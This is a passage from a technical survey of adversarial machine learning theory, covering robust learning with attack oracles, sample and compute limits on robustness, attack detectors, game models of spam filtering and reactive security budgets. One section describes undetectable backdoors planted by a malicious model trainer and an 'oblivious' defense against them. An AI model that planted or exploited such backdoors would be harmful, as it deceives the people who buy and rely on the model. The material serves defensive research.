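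In their model, the designer has labeled training examples but no description of the perturbation set, which is a common situation. Designers often want robustness to something like "every change a person wouldn't notice", which nobody can write down as a formula, and the sets researchers do write down are mostly convenient stand-ins. Instead of a description, the designer has a perfect attack oracle. Given a classifier and one labeled example, the oracle either returns an allowed alteration that the classifier gets wrong or reports that none exists. The designer can query it repeatedly about different classifiers, but the queries count as resources used, as do the training examples.

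Nobody has such an oracle, because finding the worst case is usually intractable. A designer could therefore do less in practice than the positive results of Montasser and colleagues suggest.

### Two measures of a class of classifiers

Whether the oracle is enough depends on the class of classifiers the learning algorithm chooses from, such as all possible weightings of 20,000 words. Learning theory has two standard measures of how rich a class is.

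The VC dimension of a class of classifiers, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, a class of spam filters might score emails in the same way and differ only in the cut-off above which they block an email. Any single email can be blocked or let through, depending on the cut-off. But with two emails, no cut-off blocks the one with the lower score and lets the other through, so the class has a VC dimension of 1. A class with a small VC dimension can't fit arbitrary labels, so if one of its members does well on a modest number of random examples, it will probably do about as well on new ones.

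The Littlestone dimension measures how hard the class is to learn when the examples come from an opponent instead of a random draw. The opponent presents inputs one at a time, the algorithm predicts each label, and the opponent reveals the true one. The opponent can choose the labels as it goes, as long as at least one classifier in the class fits all of them. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes the opponent can force on the best possible algorithm. If it is finite, the class is online learnable.

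With eight possible cut-offs, the opponent can present a score that splits them in half and contradict whatever the algorithm predicts. Four cut-offs remain, then two, then one, so the algorithm makes three mistakes. With 1,024 cut-offs it makes ten. If the cut-off can be any real number, the opponent can always find another score in between, so it can force mistakes indefinitely. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) uses thresholds on the interval from 0 to 1 as its example of a class with VC dimension 1 and infinite Littlestone dimension.

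### CycleRobust

The simpler of the two main algorithms in the 2021 paper, CycleRobust, wraps a loop around any online learning algorithm:

1. Start with the classifier that the online algorithm uses before it has seen any data.
2. Submit the current classifier and the first training example to the oracle.
3. If the oracle returns an attack, pass it to the online algorithm, labeled with the true class of the original example, and continue with the updated classifier.
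4. Do the same with each of the other training examples.
5. If this pass turned up any attack, go through all the examples again. Stop after a pass without one.

Suppose spam scores run from 1 to 9 and the training set consists of a legitimate email with score 1 and a spam email with score 9. An attacker who wants legitimate mail blocked can raise the first score to at most 7, and a spammer can lower the second to 8. The designer knows neither limit. The online algorithm always picks a cut-off in the middle of those still possible, so the first filter blocks scores above 4. The oracle returns a version of the legitimate email with score 5, and the algorithm moves the cut-off to 6. The oracle then finds no attack using the spam email, because all its versions score 8 or 9. On the second pass, the oracle returns a version of the legitimate email with score 7, and the cut-off moves to 7. The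 third pass finds no attacks, so the designer has used six queries and seen two attacks in total.

The loop has to end if some classifier in the class has a robust risk of zero. Every attack the oracle returns is then a mistake by the online algorithm on an input that this ideal classifier gets right, and the online algorithm makes at most $L$ mistakes, where $L$ is the Littlestone dimension. At most $L$ passes can turn up an attack. To get a robust risk of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, CycleRobust needs

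$$m = O\!\left(\frac{L+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right)\ \text{training examples and}\ m\cdot L\ \text{queries.}$$

For $L = 10$, a robust risk of 5 percent and 99 percent confidence, that comes to roughly 290 examples and 2,900 queries, multiplied by an unspecified constant. The guarantee holds for new inputs as well as the training examples. The proof uses the fact that a short list of examples determines the final classifier, which leaves little room for overfitting.

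The second algorithm runs CycleRobust on many small subsets of the data and combines the results by majority vote. The number of examples it needs depends on the VC dimension and a related quantity, the dual VC dimension, but no longer on $L$. However, the number of queries grows exponentially with these two dimensions, and still in proportion to $L$.

Their main result is that a designer with a perfect attack oracle can robustly learn a class if and only if the class is online learnable. The same three researchers had shown in 2019 that a designer who knows the perturbation set can robustly learn any class with a finite VC dimension. Cut-offs on the real line have a finite VC dimension but are not online learnable, so a designer who knows the perturbation set can robustly learn them, but one who sees only successful attacks cannot, however many the oracle supplies. *Bagging Robustly Learns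 VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) shows that when the designer knows the perturbation set, a vote among classifiers trained on random samples of the data achieves robustness with a number of examples that grows only linearly. It lists efficient use of oracles among the remaining challenges.

### Why the number of attacks has no limit

The proof of the "only if" half uses a longer version of the cut-off example. A class contains $T$ thresholds if there are $T$ inputs in a row and $T$ classifiers, where the first accepts only the first input, the second only the first two, and so on. In the proof, only two emails ever arrive, a legitimate one at one end of the row and a spam email at the other. They are equally common, and the designer knows all this. Alterations of the legitimate email reach up to some unknown point, and alterations of the spam email cover everything beyond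 it. One of the $T-1$ possible cut-offs classifies every alteration correctly. Each of the others fails on at least one of the two emails, so its robust risk is at least one half.

Whenever the classifier makes a mistake, the oracle in this proof returns the wrongly classified alteration closest to the original email. A query about the legitimate email then reveals whether the cut-off is too low and nothing more, and a query about the spam email reveals only whether it is too high. Montasser and colleagues prove that every learning algorithm needs at least

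$$\frac{\log_2(T-1)}{2}$$

queries for some position of the true cut-off. That is 5 queries for 1,025 thresholds and 10 for about a million. A designer who always tries the middle needs 10 and 20, so the bound is within a factor of two of the best strategy here. Cut-offs on the real line contain $T$ thresholds for every $T$, and no finite number of queries is enough for all of them.

Collecting more email wouldn't help, because the designer already knows exactly which emails arrive. The designer still needs to know the limits of the attacker's abilities, and each attack shows only one thing the attacker can do within them.

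The lower bound also depends on the oracle returning the least informative attack, which a perfect oracle may do because it can return any attack that succeeds. If the designer knew that the oracle always returned the most extreme alteration, two queries would be enough in the email example. This gives evaluators a reason to find out how far an attack can go, as well as to find one that works.

The construction also leaves no gap between what the two emails can turn into. Suppose instead that scores run from 0 to 1 and an empty stretch of at least 0.01 always separates altered legitimate mail from altered spam. Each failed guess at the middle halves the range that can contain the stretch. Seven failures would leave a range narrower than 0.01, so one of the first seven guesses must succeed. The theorems make no such assumptions about the perturbation set. Montasser and colleagues leave open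 which general assumptions would improve the guarantees.

A computer can store only finitely many cut-offs. With 32 bits, there are about 4.3 billion possible values, and the lower bound for those is 16 queries. Finite precision also limits the Littlestone dimension of a neural network. An online algorithm can label each input by majority vote among the networks that are still possible. Every mistake then eliminates at least half of them, so a class of $N$ classifiers has a Littlestone dimension of at most $\log_2 N$. For a network with a million weights of 32 bits each, that bound is 32 million.

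Such a network is therefore online learnable, and CycleRobust would work on it in principle. But if its Littlestone dimension is close to the upper bound, the theorem's guarantee of a robust risk of 1 percent requires billions of training examples and far more queries. The lower bound on queries that holds for every class grows only with $\log\log L$, and for this network it is about three. The theory therefore provides very little information about how many attacks it would take to repair a practical network.

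### When no classifier in the class is perfect

CycleRobust also assumes that the class contains a classifier with zero robust risk. If no such classifier exists, the loop may never reach a clean pass. This is likely to happen in practice, as it did with Sec-SVM and heavily altered malware.

For this case, Montasser and colleagues give an algorithm based on weighted voting. Its robust risk is at most twice the lowest that any classifier in the class can achieve, plus $\varepsilon$. If the best filter in the class has a robust risk of 10 percent, the algorithm's filter will have at most a little over 20 percent. Another algorithm removes the factor of two by running CycleRobust on every subset of the training data to find the largest one that some classifier can handle perfectly. A hundred examples have about $10^{30}$ subsets, so this algorithm is mainly useful as a proof that the stronger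 guarantee is possible.

### A list of possible attackers

A designer who lacks a full description of the attacker may still be able to list some candidate descriptions. Ashkezari (2026), in *Robust Online Learning*, studied this case with an opponent who also chooses the original inputs. The algorithm sees an altered input, predicts its class, and then receives the original input and true class.

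For a known perturbation set, Ashkezari defined a variant of the Littlestone dimension and proved that it equals the smallest mistake bound any algorithm can guarantee. Suppose instead that the true set is one of $G$ candidates. The designer runs one learning algorithm for each candidate, predicts by majority vote, and drops every algorithm that makes a mistake. When none remain, the designer restores them all and starts a new round. Each wrong vote removes at least half of the remaining algorithms, so a round includes at most about $\log_2 G$ wrong votes. The algorithm for the true set makes at most $D$ mistakes, where $D$ is the new dimension for that set, so there are at most $D+1$ rounds. The vote therefore makes at most about $(D+1)\log_2 G$ mistakes in total.

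With 1,000 candidates and $D = 5$, that is about 60 mistakes. Extending the list to a million only doubles the number, so a designer can include some unlikely attackers without raising it much. But the guarantee fails if the real perturbation set isn't on the list, and Ashkezari leaves open the harder case in which the designer has only an oracle.

### An attack finder that misses some attacks

Real attack programs sometimes fail to find an attack that exists. Montasser and colleagues show what a designer can still guarantee with one. The procedure attacks fresh examples one after another and updates the classifier after every successful attack. It stops when the same classifier has survived

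$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{L}{\delta}$$

attacks in a row. For $L = 10$, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, that is 138 attacks. A classifier that fails against 5 percent of attacks has less than one chance in a thousand of surviving that many, and the procedure tries at most 11 classifiers, so the chance of accepting a bad one stays under 1 percent.

The result only covers future attacks by the same program, and only if that program doesn't learn or change over time. If the program can only misspell words, the final filter may still let through every spam email padded with innocent words. Montasser and colleagues acknowledge that predictors secured against one attack may be vulnerable to another, but they see a benefit in a standard way to turn any new attack into a defense, since it could shorten the time needed to respond. They knew of no proof that the results of adversarial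 training, a practical relative of these methods, generalize even to future attacks by the program used in training.

The third model has a live attacker, who may be imperfect and may change tactics at any time. After each successful attack, the designer sees the altered input and its true label and updates the classifier. If some classifier in the class withstands every attack this attacker can make, the attacker succeeds at most $L$ times, because each success is a mistake by an online learning algorithm. For classes with many thresholds, some attackers are again guaranteed at least $\log_2(T-1)/2$ successes, even if the designer knows exactly how ordinary inputs are distributed.

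A limit on the total number of successful attacks is more than most defenses can offer, but those attacks can still come at any time, even years later, and a stolen fortune counts the same as one unwanted email. The designer also has to notice each success. A spam filter's users will probably report the spam that reaches them, while an intruder has every reason to hide a successful intrusion.

### Not enough examples

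A designer can also know exactly what changes the attacker can make and still fail. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) assumes a known perturbation set, in which the attacker may shift every feature by up to $\varepsilon$, and examines how many training examples a classifier needs to be robust.

In their main model, there are two equally common classes and $d$ features. The features of one class scatter around a list of averages, and those of the other class scatter around the same averages with opposite signs. The averages have a typical size of 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of up to a constant times $d^{1/4}$. A single training example is then enough for an ordinary error of at most 1 percent. To achieve robustness, a learning algorithm needs more than about

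$$\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}$$

examples, up to a constant. With fewer, the robust error at the upper end of the noise range is close to one half or worse, whatever the algorithm and whatever kind of classifier it produces.

For example, suppose a linear classifier uses the features of one training example as its weights, and each of the 10,000 features has an average of +1 or −1 and noise with a standard deviation of 5. Each weight is mostly noise, but the weak signals in the 10,000 features add up. New inputs score about 10,000 in the right direction on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so ordinary errors are very rare. The weights have an average size of about 4, so an attacker who shifts every feature by 0.5 in the harmful direction lowers the score by 0.5 × 4 × 10,000 = 20,000, which puts nearly every input in the wrong class. Averaging 25 training examples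 instead cancels much of the noise and reduces the weights' average size to about 1.2. The same attack then lowers the score by only about 6,000, and the classifier withstands it.

An attack finder can produce any number of altered copies of the first example, but they cannot replace the other 24 because they contain no new information about the true averages.

Schmidt and colleagues also describe a case in which the designer can avoid needing extra data. In their second model, every feature is either +1 or −1 and is only somewhat more likely to take the value typical of its class. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But if the attacker can shift features by less than 1, the designer can undo the attack completely by rounding every feature back to +1 or −1 before classifying. Robustness then takes no more data than ordinary accuracy. They tested this on MNIST, a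 set of handwritten digits in which most pixels are almost black or almost white. Adding a rounding step gave nearly the best robustness known at the time against shifts of up to 0.1. The idea for rounding came from looking at the data, and a list of attacks would not have suggested it directly.

There is no such shortcut for color photographs. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a network trained on attacks withstood them on nearly all its training images but on only 47 percent of new ones, the best published result in 2018. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 may be too small to train a standard network robustly. Their theorem doesn't prove this, because it concerns two artificial distributions and nobody knows how closely photographs resemble either one.

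### Not enough computing power

Even with enough data, finding a robust classifier may take too much computation. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), and later Garg and colleagues (2020), constructed classification tasks for which no efficient algorithm can learn a robust classifier if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. On such a task, a complete list of a classifier's weaknesses would be of little use to its designer, because no feasible learning algorithm could remove them.

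In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) calls these tasks "unnatural" and gives a reason to think that photographs are different. People can presumably recognize objects in slightly altered photographs, so some efficient process for doing so must exist. This argument is reasonable for images but weaker for malware or network traffic, where people have no comparable ability.

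### Detecting attacks instead of classifying them

A designer who can't make the classifier robust might add a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. Tramèr proved that, apart from computing time, detection is only easier than robust classification by a factor of two, even though a detector doesn't have to work out what the original input was.

A detector in this sense is a classifier that may also answer "reject". It is robust at distance $\varepsilon$ on an input if it classifies the unaltered input correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every version within that distance. Suppose a designer has a spam detector that is robust when a spammer changes up to four words. The designer can turn it into an ordinary filter that never rejects anything and is robust to changes of two words:

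1. Run the detector on the incoming email. If it gives a class, use that class.
2. If it rejects the email, search all versions that differ from it in at most two words for one that the detector accepts, and use the class of that version.

If the spammer has changed at most two words, the search always succeeds because it covers the original email, which the detector accepts. Any other version it finds is at most two words from the incoming email, which is at most two words from the original, so that version is at most four words from the original. The detector is robust at that distance, so it must have classified the version correctly.

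The search may have to cover all of the roughly 200 million two-word variants of an email, and for images it is usually intractable. Conversely, a classifier that is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$ becomes a detector that is robust at distance $\varepsilon$ if it rejects every input that has a differently classified neighbor within $\varepsilon/2$.

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors for images. One of them supposedly handled 75 percent of inputs correctly at a distance of 2.9. If so, the theorem implies that a classifier exists, though perhaps a very slow one, with 75 percent robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30 percent. In 12 of the 14 cases, the published results implied a similar breakthrough that the detector's designers did not mention. Most designers had tested their detectors only on a fixed set of attacks, and other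 researchers later broke several with stronger ones. Among defenses with mathematical proofs of robustness, where exaggeration isn't possible, the results fit the theorem's factor of two well. The best classifier had a proven robust accuracy of 39 percent, and the best detector had 37 percent at twice the distance.

The theorem shows that the 12 results, if correct, imply a slow classifier much better than any known one. This does not prove them wrong, but Tramèr argues that extra computing time alone is unlikely to make such a classifier possible. The data requirements of Schmidt and colleagues support his argument because they hold for slow classifiers too and therefore apply to detectors, unlike the hardness results from cryptography. The proof also requires a proper measure of distance, so it does not cover attacks such as stickers placed on part of an image.

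More recent work makes the argument about computing time less certain. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) began a formal study of the difference between detecting an attack and neutralizing it. By October 2026, they and a third author had revised the paper and retitled it *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025). The new version proves that a defense that does extra computation after it sees the input can be strictly stronger than every defense that publishes a fixed model. The proof concerns generative tasks, in which a model produces an output such as text, and it relies on several advanced cryptographic tools. Given this result, nobody can assume in general that slow defenses are no better than fast ones, though it does not vindicate any of the 12 detectors.

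Gluch and colleagues show that when the attacker has roughly the square of the defender's computing power, every learnable classification task has either a defense or an attack that fools every classifier within the defender's computing power. In the second case, the designer could not escape the attack by switching to another such classifier.

### Removing a backdoor that nobody has found

In one setting, where a model may contain a backdoor, the designer can repair the model without finding any weakness. A backdoor is a hidden behavior planted by whoever trains the model. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax authority that buys a model for spotting fraudulent returns. The model is 90 percent accurate, but its maker can get any return approved by changing a detail such as how the address is written, and sells this service to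 tax evaders.

A security evaluation may have no chance of finding such a backdoor. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that a malicious trainer can plant backdoors that are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. Quanta Magazine (2023) noted that the work focused on relatively simple models. According to *Backdoors in ML*, lecture notes by Alam and Saalmann from a 2026 MIT course, the proof covers every kind of classifier if the defender can only run the model, but only some kinds if the defender can also inspect its parameters.

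Goldwasser and colleagues compare their remedy to hand washing, which removes germs whether or not anyone has seen them. The idea goes back to 1980s work on faulty programs. Suppose a calculator gives wrong answers for a random 15 percent of additions and subtractions, and a user wants $x + y$. The user picks a random number $r$ and has the calculator compute $x + r$ and $y - r$, then add the two results. All three steps are right about 61 percent of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats this with new random numbers, the most common answer is almost certainly correct, even if the calculator always gets $x + y$ wrong when computing it directly and the user never finds out which sums are faulty.

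The same approach works for a model whose task is close to linear. To get an answer for an input $x^\star$ that an attacker may have chosen, the defender picks two random points on a line through $x^\star$, runs the model on both and extrapolates to $x^\star$. If the model outputs 10 at position 1 and 20 at position 2, and $x^\star$ is at position 5, the answer should be 50, regardless of the model's output at $x^\star$. The defender repeats this with other lines and takes the median. Each point on its own has to look like a random input, because the model is accurate on most random inputs and the attacker can't corrupt many of them without lowering the model's measured accuracy.

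This needs no new labeled data, and the number of questions doesn't grow with the number of features. But extending a line magnifies small errors. With 100 features, the model has to be accurate to within 0.0005 on most inputs to guarantee a repaired answer accurate to within 1. Goldwasser and colleagues reduce this loss of accuracy for tasks where the noise in the true labels is harmless, and they extend the method to polynomials. For another group of tasks, which includes shallow decision trees, they produce a complete clean model. They use the suspect model to find which combinations of features matter, then estimate their weights from clean data.

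Their definition of security requires the repaired answers to have good average accuracy and to be practically the same whichever accurate model the attacker supplied. It does not require any particular answer to be true. The defender can check the accuracy of the supplied model on a few random examples. The method does not depend on how the errors got into the model, so it also covers errors that nobody planted.

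The guarantee holds only if the true labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial or a function from one of the other structured families, and the inputs follow a known distribution. Randomized smoothing, which classifies an input by a vote among slightly altered copies of it, doesn't need this kind of global structure, but an attacker can defeat it by corrupting the whole neighborhood of a chosen input.

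No one has yet shown that the tasks people buy models for have enough structure. Alam and Saalmann list questions that were still open in April 2026, including what kind of structure removing a backdoor requires, whether natural language has any such structure, and how well the method works in practice.

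## Game models: repair before the attack or after it

The attack oracle in the previous section spends nothing to find attacks and gains nothing from them. Real attackers spend time and money, and they stop when attacks are no longer profitable. Game models include these costs and gains, and researchers have used them to argue about when a designer should build countermeasures. Biggio and colleagues favor the proactive arms race, in which the designer anticipates attacks so that attackers must spend more to find them. The opposing view is that a defender who waits and learns from real attacks can do about as well and wastes less effort.

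### A filter that expects disguises

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, worked out the anticipating approach for a naive Bayes spam filter, a generative classifier that treats the words in an email as independent. The game has three moves:

1. The designer trains the filter on email that nobody has tampered with.
2. For each spam email the filter would catch, the spammer finds the cheapest changes that get it through, and makes them if they cost less than a delivered email is worth.
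3. The designer computes a new filter that is the best reply to this behavior.

For the third move, the designer needs to know how often an email $x'$ will arrive as spam once the spammer has disguised everything worth disguising:

$$P_A(x'\mid\text{spam})=\sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'}P(x\mid\text{spam})$$

Here $A(x)$ is the email the spammer sends in place of $x$, so the sum covers every original that would end up as $x'$.

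The four-word filter from the beginning gives an email with only "pills" a score of 3 − 1 = 2 and catches it. If the spammer can only add words, the easiest disguise is to add both "meeting" and "agenda", which lowers the score to −2. Suppose emails with only "pills" make up 30 percent of untouched spam and 4 percent of legitimate mail, while emails with "pills", "meeting" and "agenda" make up 0.1 percent and 0.7 percent. After the disguise, the three-word version makes up at least 30.1 percent of spam, 43 times its share of legitimate mail, so the new filter blocks it. The new filter accepts an email with only "pills", because a spammer would have disguised it.

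Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam emails. They set the value of a delivered spam email at 20 times the cost of adding a word. Without an attack, the ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam emails. When the spammer added words, it missed all 481, while the new filter missed 93. The new filter blocked no legitimate emails, and the ordinary one blocked two. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 spam emails and the new one missed 164.

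But this spammer behaves as the designer assumed. If a real spammer decides padding isn't worth the trouble and sends the "pills" email unchanged, the new filter lets it in, although the old one would have caught it.

They also let the game continue, with both sides relying on a model learned from the latest round. The spammer padded emails with the most innocent-looking words, the next model stopped treating those words as innocent, and the spammer dropped them. The model after that treated them as innocent again, so the spammer went back to using them. The filter's performance kept alternating between two levels instead of settling.

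### Both sides choosing at once

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. Dalvi and colleagues didn't compute one for their game because doing so is generally intractable. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) gives conditions under which a somewhat different game has exactly one equilibrium, and algorithms that find it.

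In this game, the designer chooses the filter's weights $w$ while the senders turn each of the $n$ training emails $x_i$ into an altered version $\dot x_i$. Neither side sees the other's choice first. When all emails count equally, the two sides minimize

$$\text{designer:}\quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell_d(w\cdot\dot x_i,\,y_i)+\frac{\rho_d}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

$$\text{senders:}\quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell_s(w\cdot\dot x_i)+\frac{\rho_s}{2n}\sum_i\lVert\dot x_i-x_i\rVert^2$$

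The designer's loss $\ell_d$ is high when the filter gets the true class $y_i$ wrong, and the senders' loss $\ell_s$ is high when an email looks like spam. The parameter $\rho_d$ sets the penalty for large weights, and $\rho_s$ sets the penalty for altering an email. The two sides' interests conflict but need not be exact opposites, because a spammer wants to make money and doesn't care about the filter's error rate as such.

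If a game has several equilibria and each side plays its part of a different one, both may do arbitrarily badly. That is why uniqueness matters. At least one equilibrium exists if the losses are smooth and convex, the penalties are strongly convex, and each side chooses from a bounded, convex set of options. Most standard learning methods come close to this. To guarantee that there is only one, Brückner and colleagues also require that:

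- both losses have the same curvature at every score, as when the senders' loss mirrors the designer's;
- the cost of altering one email doesn't depend on how the senders alter the others, unless each email matters equally to both sides;
- the product of $\rho_d$ and $\rho_s$ is large enough.

For the paper's version of logistic regression with equally weighted emails, a product $\rho_s\rho_d$ of at least 1 is enough to ensure a single equilibrium. If altering email carries little penalty for the senders, for example $\rho_s = 1/8$, the designer has to set $\rho_d$ to at least 8, which keeps the classifier's weights small. In the paper's experiments, the algorithms still found a single equilibrium when the product was too small by a factor of up to four, but not always beyond that.

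They then compared this filter with ordinary logistic regression on email from a commercial provider, using a score that combines the share of spam caught with the share of flagged email that is spam. The ordinary filter scored 0.957 without an attack and 0.912 against senders who played the equilibrium. The game-based filter scored 0.924 without an attack and 0.925 under one, so it lost more without an attack (0.033) than it gained under one (0.013). On three other collections, the loss without an attack was between 0.001 and 0.017.

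A more convincing test used real email from later periods, with no simulated attack. Over 20 periods in each of the four collections, the game-based filter did significantly better than ordinary logistic regression in 59 comparisons and significantly worse in 5. Against a filter built to withstand the worst possible deletion of words, it did significantly better in 57 and significantly worse in 5. This suggests that modeling what spammers want works better than assuming they want to do as much harm as possible. However, computing the equilibrium took up to 150 times as long as ordinary training, and the game-based filter had little advantage on a collection that covered only a few months.

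### What the spammer pays and earns

Both games require the designer to know the attacker's costs and aims, which a security evaluation doesn't measure. An evaluation can show that changing two words gets an email past a filter, but not whether those changes are costly for the spammer or how much the spammer earns from a delivered email.

Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate the senders' cost parameter $\rho_s$ from past email. They trained filters on samples from the oldest 2,000 messages, tuned them on samples from the next 2,000 and tested them on the rest. They could estimate the designer's parameter this way, but $\rho_s$ made almost no difference to performance on the tuning data. On later email, however, the parameters mattered a lot. They concluded that $\rho_s$ is difficult to estimate without labeled examples of the altered email or some other knowledge of the senders.

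Dalvi and colleagues acknowledged that the two sides were unlikely to know each other's parameters, but thought rough guesses were usually possible. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek objected to assuming that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly. In *Adversarial classification*, Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) objected more broadly to assuming common knowledge, and replaced the attacker's unknown costs, gains and beliefs with probability distributions. Their method draws many possible attackers from these distributions, computes each one's best attack and counts how often each attack occurs.

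Suppose 700 of 1,000 simulated spammers would pad the "pills" email and 300 would send it unchanged. The designer then expects 9 percent of spam to contain only "pills", compared with 4 percent of legitimate mail. If both kinds of mail are equally common and both kinds of error equally bad, the filter blocks the plain version as well as the padded one. Allowing for uncertainty about the spammer therefore lets the designer catch the plain email that the previous filter let through. But the designer still has to choose the distributions. One describes what the spammer believes about the filter, which depends on what the spammer thinks the designer believes, and so on. Naveiro and colleagues suggest stopping where the designer has no more information.

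*Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) also lets the defender use probabilities for different types of attacker. Its results still require bounds on the attackers' gains and losses, but a designer can often find these by estimating the most damage a detected or undetected attack could do.

### Learning from each attack

Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009), in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, proved that a defender can manage without any of this information under certain conditions. Their model describes how a company spends its security budget, not how it trains a classifier. The system is a graph in which each edge is a step an attacker can take, such as getting from a web server to a database, and the attacker earns a reward at each point reached. The defender divides a fixed budget among the edges. An attack $a$ under the allocation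 $d$ costs the attacker

$$\text{cost}(a,d)=\sum_{e\in a}\frac{d(e)}{w(e)}$$

where $d(e)$ is the money spent on edge $e$ and $w(e)$ is its attack surface, meaning how hard it is to defend. Spending makes an edge more expensive to use but never closes it. The defender wants to keep the return on attack low, which is the attacker's total reward divided by the total cost.

In each round, the defender commits to an allocation. The attacker, who knows it and the defender's strategy, chooses an attack, and the defender then sees which edges the attacker used. The defender begins without knowing any edges and never learns the rewards. After round $t$, the defender divides the budget among the edges seen so far in proportion to

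$$\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m_t}{t+1}}\right)^{n_t(e)/w(e)}$$

where $n_t(e)$ is the number of attacks that have used edge $e$ and $m_t$ is the number of edges seen. Frequently attacked edges get more money, particularly if they are easy to defend. The base approaches 1 over time, so each new attack moves the budget less.

Suppose a spammer has two routes past a filter, misspelling words and adding innocent ones. Both routes have an attack surface of 1, every attack earns 1, and the budget is 1.

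| Round | Budget on misspelling | Budget on padding | Spammer's choice | Spammer's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | misspelling | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | padding | 0 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | padding | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.61 | misspelling | 0.39 |

After the third round, the defender has seen two padding attacks and one misspelling attack. The base is $1+\sqrt{2\ln 2/4}$, or about 1.59, so the defender allocates about 1.59 times as much money to padding as to misspelling.

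The spammer's four attacks have cost 0.89 in total. The same attacks would have cost 2 against a fixed defense that put half the budget on each route. The competitive ratio is the attacker's return against the reactive defender divided by the return against the best fixed defense, and here it is about 2.3. If the spammer keeps taking the cheaper route, the ratio falls to about 1.07 after 100 rounds and 1.02 after 1,000.

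A defender who always moves the whole budget to the most recently attacked route would do much worse, because the spammer could alternate between the routes and never pay anything. Barth and colleagues warn against this overreaction, and Dalvi and colleagues' filters had a similar problem when they learned only from the latest round.

The main theorem says that for any margin $\alpha$ above zero, the ratio is at most $1+\alpha$ after enough rounds, whatever the attacker does. A sufficient number is

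$$T\geq\left(\frac{13}{\sqrt2}\Big(1+\frac1\alpha\Big)W\right)^2\ln|E|$$

where $W$ is the total attack surface of the edges an attacker can start with and $|E|$ is the number of edges in the graph. For the two spam routes and a margin of 10 percent, this comes to about 28,000 rounds, or more than 500 years if the defender moves the budget once a week. The example shows that the ratio can fall much faster. But Barth and colleagues also prove that in a game with two routes, no reactive strategy can avoid a number of rounds that grows with $1/\alpha^2$ in the worst case.

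The ratio compares both defenses on the same sequence of attacks. This doesn't favor the reactive defender, since an attacker free to adapt to the fixed defense could do at least as well against it. A more serious limitation is that the proactive defense used as the benchmark never changes, while the proactive designer Biggio and colleagues have in mind would anticipate attacks and also update the classifier later. Barth and colleagues say their results stay much the same if the proactive defender may move the budget a fixed number of times.

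### When waiting beats guessing

A proactive defense works only as well as its designer understands the attacker. Suppose ten targets look alike and only one is worth attacking. A defender who doesn't know which one has to spread the budget evenly, so attacking the valuable target takes a tenth of the effort it would take if the whole budget protected it. A reactive defender learns which target is valuable from the attacks.

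Mistaking the attacker's aim can be just as harmful. In another example from Barth and colleagues, the defender has a budget of 9 and two targets, worth 1 and 10. Against an attacker who maximizes profit, the best defense is to spend the whole budget on the second target, so that attacking either one yields a profit of 1. An attacker who maximizes the return on each dollar will then take the first target for free.

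In *The Iterated Weakest Link*, Böhme and Moore (2010) reached a similar conclusion with a model in which a defense blocks a threat completely. The attacker always uses the cheapest attack left, and the defender is unsure which one that is. In their example with 25 threats, a defender with no uncertainty builds 11 defenses at the start and suffers no attacks, so waiting has no advantage. With moderate uncertainty, a defender with only one chance to invest builds 12 and earns a 31 percent return on security spending. A defender who can add defenses later starts with 9 and earns 53 percent, although attacks occur in 6.1 percent of rounds, up from 2.4 percent. With high uncertainty, the defender with one chance builds none.

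Böhme and Moore count only the defender's own costs, so the harm to others could still justify more early investment. They also found that large up-front costs make early defenses more attractive when uncertainty is moderate. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends *The Iterated Weakest Link* to cover work done before a product's release. In its model, early security work reduces the defender's uncertainty and raises the attacker's costs. A security evaluation could reduce that uncertainty even when it doesn't lead directly to a repair.

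Who moves first also depends on how quickly each side adapts. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) consider a spam filter that retrains every few hours while spammers change their emails once a week. A spammer then gains little from fooling the current filter and has to choose emails that will still work after the filter retrains. The spammer effectively moves first, which reverses the order in the game of Dalvi and colleagues. Zrnic and colleagues prove that both sides prefer this order in a logistic regression model where people can change their features but not their true class. A defender can therefore choose to react quickly as a deliberate strategy.

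### Applying the result to classifiers

The guarantee for reactive defense applies to averages over many rounds, and in the worked example the first attack on each route met no defense. If a fingerprint and face check guards a vault, the first successful impostor may take everything, leaving no second round in which to apply the lesson. Barth and colleagues accept that reactive defense is unsuitable for catastrophic attacks, so designers have a strong reason to anticipate them, even if their guesses about the attacker are poor.

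The defender also has to notice the attacks. If users report misspelled spam but nobody recognizes padded spam as a separate route, the defender never spends any of the budget on padding. The spammer can then use it unopposed indefinitely, and the competitive ratio has no upper limit. Missing a random share of the attacks on every route is probably less harmful, since the counts stay roughly in proportion and the defender only learns more slowly. Decoy attacks don't break the guarantee either, as long as the defender sees the real ones too.

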